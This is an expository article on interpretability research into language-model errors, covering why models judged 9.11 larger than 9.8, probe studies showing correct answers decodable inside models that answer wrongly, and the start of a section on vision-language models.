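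On one set of shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83, and influential training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89. On a second set, heatmaps scored at least 0.98 for all three cues, including random noise spread over the whole image. The concept-based method did worst overall, scoring 0.57 to 0.74.

On the second set of shapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model at least 98% of the time, even from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes. People looking at the same heatmaps would see nothing obviously wrong. Learning a false cue had evidently changed how the models processed images without it.

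The classifier learned from 70 models labeled "faulty", all of which relied on the same cue. Cardozo and colleagues present this as detecting unknown cues, which is true in the sense that the classifier never received a description of the cue. But an engineer with a single suspect model has no such collection, and could build one only by guessing the cue and training models to rely on it. A stricter test would train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe, then try it on models that rely on a tag. If it still succeeded, heatmaps would contain a general sign that a model has learned a false cue, and an investigator could detect the fault without knowing the cue.

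## Why a language model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024, people in China began asking chatbots whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Moonshot's chatbot Kimi both answered wrongly until users added "in terms of numerical value". The South China Morning Post reports that Kimi also corrected itself when a user led it through the problem step by step. Nobody had deliberately introduced this error, and its cause was unknown.

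Researchers have since proposed three explanations, which involve neurons for Bible verses, the way models store digits, and the layout of the prompt. The explanations come from studying the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that makes the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11, and of similar models. Researchers tested each explanation by changing a model's activations, but some of the experiments give much stronger evidence than others, and one did not involve decimals.

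### Neurons for Bible verses

In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce published Monitor, a program for looking inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. Monitor works with neurons, the single units in the model's feed-forward parts. The user picks a piece of the model's output, and Monitor ranks the neurons by their attribution to it. For a neuron with activation a, this is

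attribution = a × ∂m/∂a

where m is the model's score for the chosen output and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each extra unit of activation, its attribution is 0.6. That is an estimate of how far m would fall with the neuron off, and it is exact only if m changes along a straight line.

The ranking identifies neurons only by number. Their names come from a catalogue in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who used a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) explains the procedure. A program collects the texts that activate a neuron most, and a language model proposes several descriptions of them. A second model then tries to predict the neuron's activations from each description,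 and the description that gives the best predictions becomes the neuron's entry. Transluce's system also groups neurons with similar descriptions and gives each group a title, but it does not test the titles against activations.

For the decimal comparison, the groups Monitor returned concerned Bible verses, dates and the attacks of September 11. These suggest a reason for the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. The catalogue covered every neuron and was not built for decimals in particular, so nobody had to suspect Bible verses in advance, just as nobody had to suspect the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

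The team tested the idea on 1,280 comparisons. The unaltered model got 55% right, little better than guessing. With the Bible-verse neurons switched off, it got 76% right. Switching off randomly chosen neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%, so the improvement depended on which neurons were off. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons still left more than half of the errors (about 307 of 576), so those neurons cannot be the whole cause.

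Meng and colleagues gave two other possible explanations for the improvement. One is that the neurons interfere with the model's answer whatever they stand for. Switching off random neurons does not rule this out, because most of them probably do little on such a prompt. A better control would be neurons that are just as active during the comparison but have unrelated descriptions, such as cooking. The other explanation is that the neurons have several roles. A neuron that responds to "Matthew 9:11" may also respond to any two numbers with a mark between them, and the catalogue might record only the verses.

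The attribution formula is another weak point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Transluce, compared two ways of choosing the neurons that matter for making a verb agree with its subject. One was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps between two activation values. The other, RelP, calculates the gradient once, in a simplified copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones. RelP did better in almost every setting. With the other neurons fixed at their average values, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced the model's preference between the two verb forms almost perfectly.

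One version of RelP doesn't need a contrasting sentence. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers often have no hypothesis to base one on. Rerunning the decimal comparison with this version would show whether the Bible-verse neurons still rank high.

### Digits and sizes

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, it would be more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They also gave it pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit and asked which was larger. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.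 If it compared the numbers by size, it should find 121 and 621 much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

From these patterns they guessed that the model stores each digit separately, and they trained probes to check. Each probe maps the activations for a number to a point on a circle, with the target for digit t in base b at

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, the digits sit around the circle like the hours on a ten-hour clock. Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit in each of 15 bases, using 1,800 numbers for training and 200 others for testing. The base-10 probes recovered every digit of the number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the rate was 20% or less. A probe for the whole value, with 2,000 positions on a single circle, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

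Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with the number itself, and reversed the activations at layer 3 along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. Reversing the tens digit should therefore turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar edit to a straight-line representation of the value gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva had to enlarge the reversed signal by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number, and they acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

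The experiment does not show that the model compares numbers by their digits, because adding zero only requires copying a number, and copying requires its digits. A stricter test would change a digit in the model's internal representation during a comparison. If the model compares by digits, turning the 2 in "21 or 43" into a 7 should make it call the first number larger.

Levy and Geva worked only with whole numbers, and their finding does not predict the error with 9.11. A model that compared 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left would find 9 and 9 equal, then 8 greater than 1, and answer correctly. To get it wrong, the model has to treat what follows the point as the whole numbers 8 and 11, which it can do whether it stores 11 as a single quantity or as two digits. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) cites the digit finding as an explanation of the decimal error, but the finding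 is not enough to explain it on its own.

The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "9.11" often enters a model as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and "9.9" as "9", "." and "9", and suggests that the model compares the last tokens. The survey also says that the tokens carry no continuous magnitude, but this is hard to reconcile with its explanation, since a model needs some information about size to rank 11 above 9. Models do sometimes compare parts of a quantity without combining them properly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied questions such as whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m, and found that the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units explained the models' preferences better than the actual lengths did.

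There is also good evidence that models represent size. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the larger number 94.8% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 55.1% of the time. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) plots two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose responses to "17" and "seventeen" nearly coincide, as expected if they respond to size. This overlap is weak evidence against the model representing digits separately, because Levy and Geva's digit probes also worked on number words, with up to 68.6% accuracy at the best layer.

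None of this shows that models use size when they compare numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested that in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* by patching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, copying activations from a run on the numbers 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, so the patch had carried over the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60 itself. A single direction in the layer 13 activations, along which numbers lie in order of size, was enough to control the comparison. This result is more striking because Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time.

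These findings are compatible if models use different representations for different tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. The neurons' responses repeat at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and switching them off reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. A response that repeats every 10 numbers depends only on the last digit, which helps with addition but is of little use for judging size. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison. They tested only pairs with different first digits, whereas most of Levy and Geva's pairs shared a first digit, as 9.8 and 9.11 do. So neither study shows how Llama compares these two numbers.

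### A repair at layer 10

Sandoval noticed that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the mistake only with some prompt layouts. The model is right when the prompt is the plain question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" followed by "Answer:". It is wrong when "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" after it, and always or nearly always wrong with the official chat layout, which surrounds the question with special markers.

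His first hypothesis was that these extra labels and markers, which he calls format tokens, take up attention that the model needs for the numbers. Measurements at layer 10 seemed to support this, with format tokens accounting for 75.6% of the attention output when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded. He then set the share to values from 40% to 60%, but this did not affect the error. That range includes the level at which the plain prompt works, so the difference in attention was a side effect of the layout, not the cause of the mistake.

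He also used the logit lens to find where the two runs diverge. At layer 25, the token "9" had become the leading prediction with the plain prompt. With the "Q:" prompt, "9" had a probability of only 0.3%, and "both" led with 36.5%. Sandoval takes the "9" as the start of the correct answer, 9.8, but it could also be the start of 9.11. The lens shows that the model was about to output a number with the plain prompt and not with the "Q:" prompt, but it does not show which number was more likely in either run.

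Next he tried patching, which means copying activations from the successful run into the failing one. Copying a whole layer's activations produced gibberish. Copying only the attention part's output had no clear benefit at layers 6 to 9, corrected the answer at layer 10, and failed at layers 11 to 28. Copying in the opposite direction made the plain prompt fail. This is evidence that the information passing through layer 10's attention can decide the answer, at least for 9.8 and 9.11.

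The paper reports that the repair worked in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. That interval assumes independent trials, but the runs used temperature zero, at which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so a thousand repeats of one prompt are essentially one trial. The paper also gives the chat layout's error rate as 95% in some places and 100% in others. The 95% figure is puzzling because repeats at temperature zero should give essentially the same result every time. An appendix comparing six models reports ten runs for each, yet its error rates include 95% and 85%, which ten runs cannot produce.

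To judge how far the finding extends, we need other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | Plain prompt | "Q:" prompt | "Q:" prompt after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

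The text describes this as success on 80% of the pairs, but in the table the error appears in two pairs and the repair works for one of them. Sandoval suggests that 10.9 and 10.11 may behave differently because they have two digits before the decimal point. With so few pairs, it is equally possible that the repair works only for 9.8 and 9.11.

His boldest claim concerns attention heads, the 32 parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. He reports that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, that seven never are, and that odd-numbered heads never help. Nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so this claim would need strong evidence, but the paper is inconsistent. He writes in one passage that the repair needs all 32 heads, in a chart caption that even-numbered heads succeed individually, and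 elsewhere that a single head never succeeds.

The transplant is also in doubt. The paper sometimes describes it as replacing the attention output and sometimes as replacing the attention weights, which are different operations. The transplant copies by position in the prompt, but the "Q:" at the start shifts every later word, so the output for one word may land on another. One appendix even lists the "Q:" prompt as the one that works. The dependence on layout is easy for others to check and may well be real, but someone should repeat the experiment on many pairs before the account of the heads is accepted.

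### Rival causes or stages of one process

The three accounts could describe successive steps. Llama might first store the 8 and the 11 after the point as separate whole numbers. It would then have to interpret the point as marking a decimal, a verse or a date, and neurons for verses and dates would make the wrong reading more likely. The layout of the prompt would also influence the reading. The layers studied loosely fit this order, since Levy and Geva intervened at layer 3 and Sandoval at layer 10.

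In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that context changes how a model reads a number. They asked six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to rate how similar pairs of whole numbers are. They compared the ratings with the numerical distance between the two numbers and with the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. On average, the numerical measure alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, the character measure alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. The character measure's share rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers, so context changed the balance between the two readings but removed neither. Adding "in terms of numerical value" may have helped ChatGPT and Kimi in the same way, though it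 also changed the layout of the prompt.

The accounts also make different predictions. If Llama only compares the tokens after the point, 8.7 and 8.12 should cause the same error as 9.8 and 9.11, because 12 is larger than 7, but in Sandoval's table they do not. The difference may be due to 9.11's association with September 11, which favours Transluce's explanation. However, the model also failed on 10.11, which has no such association, and five pairs are too few to decide between the accounts.

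Sandoval examined neurons using Monitor's published code. Those he compared were about as active on "9.11" with the plain prompt as with the chat layout (1.68 and 1.80 for one neuron). He also tried to steer eight neurons that were more active with the chat layout towards their activations in the successful run, but this never fixed the answer. This doesn't refute the Bible-verse account, because he chose the eight by how they differed between layouts, not by what they respond to. It does suggest that such neurons don't explain why the layout matters. They may push towards the error under every layout but cause it only under some.

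An informative experiment would use pairs that look like neither verses nor dates, such as 383.8 and 383.11. No book of the Bible has 383 chapters. The mistake should become much rarer with these numbers if the verse and date readings cause it, but remain as common if the model compares the last tokens. Half of the prompts should put the larger number second, because Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number regardless of size in Yuchi and colleagues' tests, and 9.11 comes second in Sandoval's prompts. A bias toward the second number can't explain all of Llama-3.1's answers, since it correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12, but it could add to the errors.

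A second experiment would combine the two repairs by transplanting the layer 10 attention output into a failing run while holding the Bible-verse neurons in later layers at their pre-transplant values. If the answer stays wrong, the transplant works through those neurons, and the two diagnoses describe stages of one process. Otherwise, the transplant works some other way. Hindupur and colleagues used this technique on Qwen. They patched in the two numbers' sizes while freezing 12 neurons that seemed to compare them, and the patch lost much of its effect.

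For now, the Bible-verse explanation has the best support, because its test covered 1,280 comparisons and included a control. Sandoval's repair shows that the layout matters for one pair of numbers, and Levy and Geva's finding is about how models store numbers, not about this mistake. Even the combined experiment might find two causes of the same wrong answer, since a successful repair does not prove that there is only one.

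### The error in newer models

Recent models no longer make the original mistake. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll of GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, all four answered no. Their explanations either rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 or compared the tenths.

Some models have since made the reverse mistake. In *9.9 vs 9.11*, Liang (2025) found that all the models he tested in July 2025 got the decimal question right. He then asked which software version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Version 9.11 is the later one, because the part after the point is read as a whole number and 11 is larger than 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but also explained its answer as if the numbers were decimals. Liang's explanation is that developers fixed the original error by making models assume that such questions are about mathematics.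 If so, models could still fail when the context calls for a different reading.

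## Letter counts, sums and copied values: when the right answer is inside the model

A language model can give a wrong answer even when a probe can recover the right one from its activations. This happened when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared numbers in different notations, and it also happens in models that process images. The probe's success does not prove that the model represented the answer and failed to output it, because a probe is a trained classifier and may have computed the answer from other information in the activations. This problem comes up in experiments on counting letters, adding numbers and copying a word from earlier in a text.

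### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers regardless of the word, so the mistakes did not look like slips in counting. Versions up to four times larger did no better, and most versions trained to follow instructions switched between 1 and 2.

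*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that tokenization, a popular explanation for letter-counting errors, is not enough to explain them. A model receives tokens rather than letters, but to count the r's in a word, it would only have to store how many each token contains and add them up. If "strawberry" enters the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter appears in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the count within a single token were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the probe had to predict the total for the whole word, accuracy stayed above 80%. It fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes could decode the count whether or not the model answered correctly. Datta and colleagues conclude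 that the models compute the count but fail to use it.

### Whether the probe does the counting

If activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task. The paper's main example was a probe that reads a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, so "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 31. Nothing in ELMo's activations corresponds to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

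A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about what ELMo's activations contain.

Datta and colleagues did not run control tasks. They argue that memorised labels would have been useless because no test word appeared in training. That is a good response to the concern about memorisation, but a probe can also learn a shortcut that works on new words. For example, words with three p's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that detects word length can predict the count with fair accuracy.

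*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts matter. The researchers compared probes on 16 open models with simple predictors that used only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On their first letter-counting test, the probes beat the best of these predictors in only 2 models. When the researchers chose words and letters so that length, the number of repeated letters and the letter in the question no longer revealed the answer, the probes beat the best predictor in 14 models.

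Counts are therefore decodable from most of these models, but a probe's raw accuracy can greatly overstate how much information about the count a model holds. On the redesigned test and a similar test of counting the different letters in a word, the probes beat the models' own answers by about 10 to 15 percentage points. The gap was much larger in Datta and colleagues' study, where the probes scored above 80% and the models near 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts, and Acharya and colleagues gave the models three worked examples. It still suggests that Datta and colleagues' models may have held less information about the count than the probes' accuracy implied.

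*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, sets a stricter standard for saying that activations encode an answer. A probe must recover the answer, and its output must flip when a small change to the question reverses that answer. Sham and random probes must do no better than chance. In letter counting, changing "apple" to "ample" should lower the probe's count of p's from 2 to 1. A probe that relied on word length would fail this test because both words have five letters.

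### What happens in the last layers

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, how much more probability the model gave to its eventual wrong count than to the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. The final layer's attention part added 9 points and its feed-forward part 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward part accounted for nearly all of the increase, adding about 7.5 points. The researchers describe these components as a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right answer.

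The measurements do not show that the model had a right answer to suppress. They come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong count must end up with a higher probability than the correct one. If the earlier layers give little probability to any number, that difference can only appear in the late layers. A model that never counted letters and favoured 1 could produce the same curve. The evidence would be stronger if the correct count were more probable than the wrong one in a middle layer and became less probable later.

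The researchers also tried patching. They ran the model on "The number of a's in apple is" and on the same prompt with "ada", whose answer is 2. They then copied activations from the "apple" run into the "ada" run and measured how far the preference for 1 returned:

restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here m is the logit of the "apple" answer minus the average logit of its main rivals, and the "apple" run is the clean one. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference, and a negative value means the patch weakened it further. No attention head carried the count by itself. Small effects were scattered across many layers, and one late head in Qwen had a restoration of about −10% to −15%. The team used only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer in the clean run, so this experiment mostly describes how the model succeeds. A direct test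 of the suppression claim would be to switch off the late components on prompts the model gets wrong and check whether the right count appears.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) argues instead that the count is present but has little effect on the answer because it is poorly aligned with the output weights for the digits. A model's output step has a row of weights for every token and multiplies the final activations by that row to get the token's logit. After Garcia retrained only the digit rows, the model was right 60.7% to 100% of the time across four tasks when it could choose only among digits, but its answers in free text did not improve. Training a small set of extra weights in the attention layers raised free-text accuracy to 83.1%.

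These repairs face the same objection as a probe. The digit rows are a linear classifier that reads the final activations, so retraining them amounts to training a probe and using it as the model's output. The result still shows that the count can be decoded after the last layer, so the late layers have not erased it. Training the attention weights might have fixed the routing, as Garcia believes, or it might have taught the model to count.

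Counting errors may also have no single cause. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that different model families gave different wrong totals for the same lists.

### Adding three-digit numbers

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 sums such as 327 + 471. The model got 3,329 of them (1.04%) wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, which is the first digit the model writes.

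The team collected 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered wrongly, and trained probes on the activations at the equals sign. They trained some probes to read the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and others to read the digit it should have written. In the last layers, the best probes of both types were right more than 90% of the time, so the probes for the correct digit must have succeeded on roughly 80% or more of the sums the model got wrong. A probe that placed the digits around a circle, as in Levy and Geva's work, did about as well as more complex ones, while a probe that placed them along a straight line failed.

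Two such probes can form an error detector that flags an error whenever they disagree. Most of the detectors Sun and colleagues built were over 90% accurate at predicting whether the model's digit was right, and some were close to 95%.

The objection to probes is harder to answer here, because the activations at the equals sign may also contain the two numbers, so a probe could add them itself. A control task would not expose this, because its random labels test only whether a probe can memorise. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at layer 5, where probes with a hidden layer could already read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to give the sum at that layer, but they could do so only much deeper in the model. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the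 sum, but the later layers may only put the two numbers into a form that is easier for a probe to add.

Interventions are a better way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads. If it does, changing the activations along the probe's direction should change the answer predictably. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this on the carries in addition. Probes could read the carry into and out of each column, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the model used the carries in the form the probes had found.

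A probe can also rely partly on information the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features behind a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B. Ablating features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe used changed it in 6%, and ablating random features changed it in 1%. Inspecting the probe's weights was not enough to tell which features the model used.

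### Predicting an error without explaining it

A detector that predicts an error does not explain it, even if the model uses everything the probes read. One of Sun and colleagues' detectors was a single small network trained only on the labels "right" and "wrong". It might respond to any sign that the model is uncertain, and its output does not identify a faulty step. By contrast, a teacher who has diagnosed that a child "takes the smaller digit from the larger" can predict exactly what the child will write for the next subtraction.

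Gemma's errors might involve carrying. The model writes the hundreds digit first, so it has to work out in advance whether the tens column will carry. A mistake here would make the hundreds digit wrong, which fits the pattern of errors, but the detectors do not test this explanation. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) comes closer to an explanation by using probes in Qwen3-4B to separate the sum of a column's own digits from the carry coming into it. An investigator could use this to check whether a particular mistake came from a dropped carry or a wrongly added column.

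The 90% figure also depends on the test set being balanced. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. In 10,000 ordinary sums, Gemma would make about 104 errors. The detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 495 false alarms.

The detectors transferred fairly well to worked word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, while those trained on the word problems reached 80% to 90%. When the model wrote its steps in ordinary prose, the best detector trained on bare sums fell to 72%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the signal does not depend on one prompt layout.

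Detecting errors did little to help the model fix them. On the steps written as equations, the best detector correctly flagged 178 errors. Telling the model that a step looked suspicious and asking it to try again corrected at most 11.8% of these errors, or about 21.

### Copying a value from earlier in the text

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) put the answer in the prompt so that the model didn't need to calculate anything. The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. To make the task harder, they repeated "banana" 12 times in the filler. In another version, one key receives several values in turn and the model must give the first. There were about 50 possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

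They distinguish two ways of failing. In a gating failure, the model does not output any of the possible answers and might produce a punctuation mark instead. In a binding failure, it outputs one of them but picks the wrong one, such as "banana". Two margins separate these cases:

gate gap = highest logit of any possible answer − highest logit of any other token

value gap = logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other possible answer

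Suppose the correct answer, "apple", has a logit of 7, the wrong answer, "banana", has 9 and a full stop has 8. The gate gap is 9 − 8 = 1, so the model gives one of the possible answers. The value gap is 7 − 9 = −2, so it gives the wrong one, which is a binding failure. If the full stop had a logit of 10, the gate gap would be −1 and the model would output the full stop, which is a gating failure.

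With 256 tokens of filler after each value, about 64% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were binding failures. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time, while a probe halfway through the model did so only 8.3% of the time. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%, so less of the information seems to reach the place where the model answers at longer distances.

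Karim and colleagues use mutual information to compare what the model has with what it uses. Let V be the correct value, H the activations where the model answers, and Y the possible answer that it scores highest. The available information is I(V; H), the used information is I(V; Y), and their ratio is the routing efficiency:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because the model computes Y from H, which cannot add information about V. A low value means that the activations contain much more information about the correct answer than the output does.

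Accuracy gives a minimum for the used information through a result called Fano's inequality. With M equally likely answers and an error rate ε,

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

In the probing experiment with 256 tokens of filler, Qwen gave the correct word the highest score of the 50 possible answers 25.5% of the time, so the error rate ε is 0.745. Identifying one word out of 50 with certainty takes 3.912 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The minimum information at Qwen's error rate is 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 73.9% accuracy, so Qwen's minimum is about 19% of the probe's.

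The 19% is not a reliable measure of how much of its information Qwen used, because neither number behind it is exact. Karim and colleagues treat the 2.32 as a rough guide, since it comes only from binding failures, and the 0.445 is a minimum, so the true figure could be much higher. A model that always named the word after the correct one on an alphabetical list would be wrong every time, yet anyone who knew the rule could work out the correct word from its answer. Its errors would be perfectly systematic, and its used information would be the full 3.912 nats.

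### Patching the copying errors

For the patching experiment, the researchers paired prompts with the same keys and values in the same positions. One had random filler, and the other had filler that repeated the competing word and led the model to answer wrongly. They copied the output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time from the random-filler run into the other run, and measured how far the correct word recovered its lead over the competitor. The table gives restoration scores, calculated as in the letter-counting study. The researchers tested Qwen on the two-key task, and Llama and Gemma on the task that asks for a key's first value.

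| Model | Best attention part | Final feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention parts restore the correct value and late feed-forward parts corrupt it. The scores support the claim about attention, since copying its output from the successful run helped in all three models. The claim about feed-forward parts does not follow, because a negative score means that the final feed-forward part of Qwen or Gemma favoured the correct word more in the failing run than in the successful one. This part may push against whichever word is ahead, which would be "apple" in a successful run and "banana" in a failing one. The negative score for the late head in the letter-counting study is weak evidence of suppression for the same reason.

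Switching a component off in the failing run is easier to interpret. Karim and colleagues switched off two of Gemma's attention heads, one at a time. Removing the first raised the correct word's logit by 0.51 relative to its competitor's, so that head had been contributing to the error. Removing the second lowered it by 0.32, so that head had been reducing the error.

The researchers also restated the correct value every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can copy a nearby value, but restating the value supplies the information again, so the result does not show that the model already had it where it was needed.

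### Evidence without a probe

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) avoids the objection to probes because it looks for the right answer without using one. It places the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. The blind spot is the fraction by which the success rate falls when the mistake is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. A fall from 80% to 28.4% would be a blind spot of 1 − 0.284/0.8 = 64.5%, which was the average for the 14 models tested. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

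A probe could not have supplied these corrections, so the models were able to find the right answers. The experiment does not show that the right answer was in the activations when a model left its own mistake uncorrected. When Tsui presented the models' natural errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a lack of ability could still explain most natural errors.

### What the investigators had to supply

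Probes require investigators to name a property in advance, which here was the number of p's, the hundreds digit or the word assigned to KEY1. This was much easier than guessing that "the classifier is reading a copyright tag", because each task has a known correct answer and the investigators only had to test whether the activations contained it. They also had to know the correct answer to measure the gap between right and wrong answers with the logit lens.

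Finding the right answer inside the model does not show why it gave the wrong one. Datta and colleagues tabulated Qwen's answers and found that it nearly always outputs 1, which they could have done without looking inside the model. Karim and colleagues already knew about the competing word because they had put it into the filler themselves.

The letter-counting and copying diagnoses concern routing, meaning how information travels from the word to the place where the model answers and whether it affects the output there. The evidence for a routing failure is stronger for copying, because the model has nothing to calculate and switching off a single head changed how strongly it favoured the correct word. In letter counting, the models may never have computed a reliable total. The addition study does not settle whether Gemma calculates the sum incorrectly or calculates it correctly and then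 writes the wrong digit.

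## Vision-language models that look at the right place and answer wrongly

The copying errors in language models have a counterpart in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Asked what a street sign says, such a model may answer wrongly even though the sign is in plain view. Two studies from 2025 examined attention weights and found that, on average, the models attended to the right part of the picture whether or not they answered correctly. Attending to the wrong part therefore usually doesn't explain the errors.

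### Measuring where a model looks

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied four open models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. For each question, they had a box marking where the answer is in the photograph.

One of the models, LLaVA-1.5, resizes each picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small network converts each list into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then receives these 576 picture tokens, followed by the question.

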